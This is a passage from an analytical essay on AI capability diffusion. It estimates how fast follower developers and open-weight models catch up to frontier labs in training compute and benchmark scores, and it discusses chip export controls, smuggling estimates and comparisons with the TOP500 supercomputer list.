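Fast-growing budgets shorten the interval further. Suppose a follower starts with a tenth of the leader's training compute and increases it fivefold a year, as the frontier has done. It reaches the leader's old level after:

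ln(10) ÷ ln(5) ≈ 1.4 years

At the TOP500 entry level's recent growth rate of 13.7 percent a year, closing the same gap would take 18 years.

A newcomer with enough money can even overtake the leader. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, passed 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute in August 2024 and six months later became the first developer to pass 10²⁶. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the big cloud companies' capital expenditure had quadrupled since GPT-4's release.

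Rethink Priorities' case studies of GPT-3 show what held followers back. The main obstacle was access to compute, and the next was finding people who could train models of that size. Data and published methods mattered much less. Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to copy GPT-3, came out after 23 months:

| | GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the final run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
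| Compute cost including trials and experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Meta's final run cost about a seventh as much, mostly because it used newer chips. A more skilled team could also manage with less money. Rethink Priorities estimated that copying GPT-3 in 2022 on a compute budget of $2 million would have taken the talent and hardware of one of the top three to seven laboratories. With $10 million, it estimated, about four people with the right experience could have done it, because they could afford failed attempts and less efficient training.

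Google and DeepMind already had the money, chips and engineers to build a model like GPT-3. According to the case studies, they were slower to do so mainly because they hadn't realised how useful such models would be, or how predictably they improved with size. GPT-3's publicity made both widely known.

### How better efficiency spreads capabilities

Matching a leader's training compute is only one way to match its model. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how performance depends on money in two steps. An investment buys a number of operations, and algorithms turn those operations into a model with a certain performance:

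operations = f_h(investment)
performance = f_a(operations) = f_a(f_h(investment))

Cheaper hardware improves the first function, f_h, and better algorithms improve the second, f_a. Either improvement has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, which helps the leader too.

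The paper's curves are conceptual, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on training and is the first to reach some capability, such as finding security holes in software without help. Hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.5-fold, so each dollar goes 3.5 times as far every year. With budgets fixed, the others wait this long:

| Budget | Wait, years | Wait with hardware progress alone, years |
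|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| $10 million | 3.7 | 13.7 |
| $1 million | 5.5 | 20.5 |

When the developer with $1 million can afford the capability, the leader's $1 billion buys a thousand times the compute it requires. More developers now have access to it, but the leader is still as far ahead as before and has probably found new capabilities.

A leader's advantage shrinks if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so a leader gains almost nothing from further improvement and the others catch up. But in trading or litigation, being slightly better than the opponent can be worth a great deal even when both are very good.

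Leaders widen the gap by increasing their budgets. The 2023 paper cites a training cost of about $4.6 million for GPT-3 and reportedly up to $100 million for GPT-4. The gap also widens because not all developers benefit equally from new methods. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture and data in detail in 2019 but published almost nothing comparable about GPT-4. Some companies widen the gap further by designing their own chips, which they get earlier and more cheaply than their customers do.

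On the other hand, the basic model assumes developers can use only what they train themselves. Most people get access to advanced AI models by paying to use them over the internet. Companies can also publish a model's parameters, and thieves can steal them.

### How fast algorithms are improving

The 2.5-fold rate comes from image recognition, where Erdil and Besiroglu found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Training costs, which also reflect cheaper hardware, have fallen faster. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. In 2022 the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the 2020 price, a fall of 3.2-fold a year. The combined rate of 3.5 is therefore reasonable for that period.

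For recent language models, a rough estimate is possible from Epoch AI's data on training compute and on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score:

| Model | Release | Training compute, FLOP | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 141 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
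| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and scored higher with less than a sixth of the compute. This implies that the compute needed to match GPT-4 fell at least 2.9-fold a year, though the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. Kimi K2 came out 28 months after GPT-4 and used a seventh of the compute. Because it is clearly better than GPT-4, the compute needed to match GPT-4 must have fallen more than 2.3-fold a year over that period.

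The last two rows show how misleading such pairs can be. Kimi K2.5 slightly outscored Grok 4 six and a half months later with 1/86 of the compute. Nobody thinks algorithms improve that fast. Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's compute could be wrong by a factor of 30, and xAI may have used its compute inefficiently. Later developers can also train on text written by a stronger model, which gives them some of the benefit of that model's training without adding to their own compute total.

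Fast progress also limits how far a longer run can replace a larger cluster, because the developer commits to its chips and methods at the start. If efficiency grows by a factor r each year, a run of T years that ends on a fixed date delivers an amount proportional to T ÷ r^T. This is largest when:

T = 1 ÷ ln(r) = 1 ÷ ln(3.5) ≈ 0.8 years

If a training run would take more than about 290 days, developers would do better to start it later with improved chips and methods. Training a model at GPT-4's scale on 2,000 H100s would also take 290 days, so a much smaller cluster would be a poor choice.

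### How quickly open-weight models catch up

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones on the ECI. The average from January 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

To calculate the delay, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available on each day and finds the last date when the frontier was not significantly better. In April 2026, for instance, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, above OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had scored 153.5 in November 2025. Going by the scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind the frontier.

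Epoch AI's test is more lenient than that, because it counts a model as having caught up if the uncertainty in the scores makes that plausible. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the average from four months to six.

Measurements on particular skills give similar or slightly longer delays:

- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the delay in cyber capabilities at six to seven months as of October 2026.
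- The UK's AI Security Institute found four to seven months in the same field, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).
- On a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, Epoch AI found about seven months.

The real delay is probably longer than the headline figure. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers optimise more heavily for public ones. The leading companies also don't always release their best models, which leaves those models out of the comparison. Epoch AI found that the best ECI scores have risen almost twice as fast since April 2024, so each month of delay now represents more progress than it used to.

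Still, a delay of months means dangerous abilities spread quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

These delays measure capability and are weak evidence of who has large amounts of compute, because a company can be a few months behind in capability but more than three years behind in training compute. Kimi K2.5 scored close to GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, but Moonshot trained it with about a quarter of the compute that OpenAI had used for GPT-4 three years before. In April 2026, the training compute of DeepSeek's largest model, V4-Pro, was still just under 10²⁵ FLOP.

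When a model can be downloaded, it also reaches people who could never have trained it. Rethink Priorities estimated that hundreds to thousands of people had the skills and resources to run a model like GPT-3 on their own in 2022. Running BLOOM, an open-weight model of similar size, for a day cost about $240 and produced 150 million words. The first downloadable model at GPT-4's scale was Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4.

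### What keeps compute exclusive for longer

Counting a developer as level with OpenAI once it has trained a single model at GPT-4's scale ignores everything else that OpenAI does with its chips. Epoch AI estimates how much computing power five leading developers had at the end of 2025. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per H100 equivalent, each could have done the work of at least one GPT-4 training run every day:

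| Developer | H100 equivalents | GPT-4-scale runs per day |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 3.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 2.7 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 2.1 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 1.7 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 1.1 |

SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, could have reached 10²⁶ FLOP in five days. So all five developers probably had enough hardware for that threshold within ten months of Grok-3, whether or not they all announced such a model. A developer with 2,000 H100s would need almost two years to reach 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and OpenAI could do more than that in a day.

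Much of this computing power goes to experiments. In 2024 OpenAI used most of its research compute for experiments rather than final training runs. GPT-3's total compute cost was about four times the cost of its final run. A follower can skip some experiments if the leader publishes its results, but leaders now publish much less.

OpenAI uses about as much compute to serve users as it does for research. A smaller developer with few users can use all its compute for training, but it has less customer revenue to pay for its next cluster. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

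Commitments like that can reserve chips, buildings and electricity years before they are ready. A developer that raises money later may find most of the new capacity already sold. Even spare capacity tends to go to leading developers, since both Google and Anthropic now rent from SpaceX. Long contracts could eventually help smaller developers if suppliers build more because they have guaranteed buyers, and the leaders then move to newer chips. Nobody knows how much older hardware smaller developers will get this way.

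American export controls on AI chips have affected the size of Chinese clusters more clearly than the dates in the first table. Zhipu passed 10²⁵ FLOP ten months after GPT-4, and ByteDance and Huawei had done so by mid-2025. A cluster the size of Huawei's Horinger, with 81,000 H100 equivalents, could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 36 days. The controls are a bigger obstacle to running many such projects at once and to serving hundreds of millions of users.

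Smuggling also weakens export controls. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the whole difference was smuggled AI servers at $45,000 per H100, it would amount to about 71,000 chips. That many chips could complete a GPT-4-scale training run in eight days, but they are less than 5 percent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Trade records can also disagree for innocent reasons, so the difference only suggests smuggling.

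### How far the supercomputer record applies to AI

The best reason to use the TOP500 as a guide is that it includes a long slowdown. The AI intervals all come from years when training compute was growing about fivefold a year, and growth like that can't last. In its median projection, Epoch AI expects growth in spending on the largest training run to fall to 20 percent a year after 2030, as power and chips run short. If hardware still improved 1.4-fold a year, training compute on runs of the same length would grow by 1.2 × 1.4 = 1.68 a year. These are the waits for a follower growing at that rate:

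| Follower's starting share of the leader's training compute | Wait at fivefold growth, years | Wait at 1.68-fold growth, years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| 1/100 | 2.9 | 8.9 |

The smaller follower's wait would be about as long as the early supercomputer lags. Such a change is also easy to miss. In the TOP500, the lag was already growing while the six-to-eight-year rule still looked sound.

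This argument is weaker for capability than for compute. If algorithms kept improving 2.5-fold a year through the slowdown, the smaller follower would match the leader's old model in 3.2 years instead of 8.9. Progress in algorithms might slow too, though, because researchers need compute to test new ideas.

The case against using the TOP500 is that its lag measures how long 500 machines take to match an old leader at 64-bit arithmetic, while the question in AI is whether a fifth or tenth developer can train a comparable model. That developer can rent chips, run them for longer or use a better algorithm, none of which would improve its rank on the TOP500. Applying the TOP500 lag of six to eight years, or fifteen, to AI would therefore be a mistake.

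But the formula for the lag doesn't depend on Linpack. It uses the gap and the growth rate, and gives sensible estimates for AI clusters and training runs as well as for supercomputers. The TOP500 also has a long record of the pattern Pilz, Heim and Brown describe, in which access spreads while the leader moves ahead. By the time the 500th system matched ASCI Red's debut speed, for example, BlueGene/L led the list at 128 times that speed.
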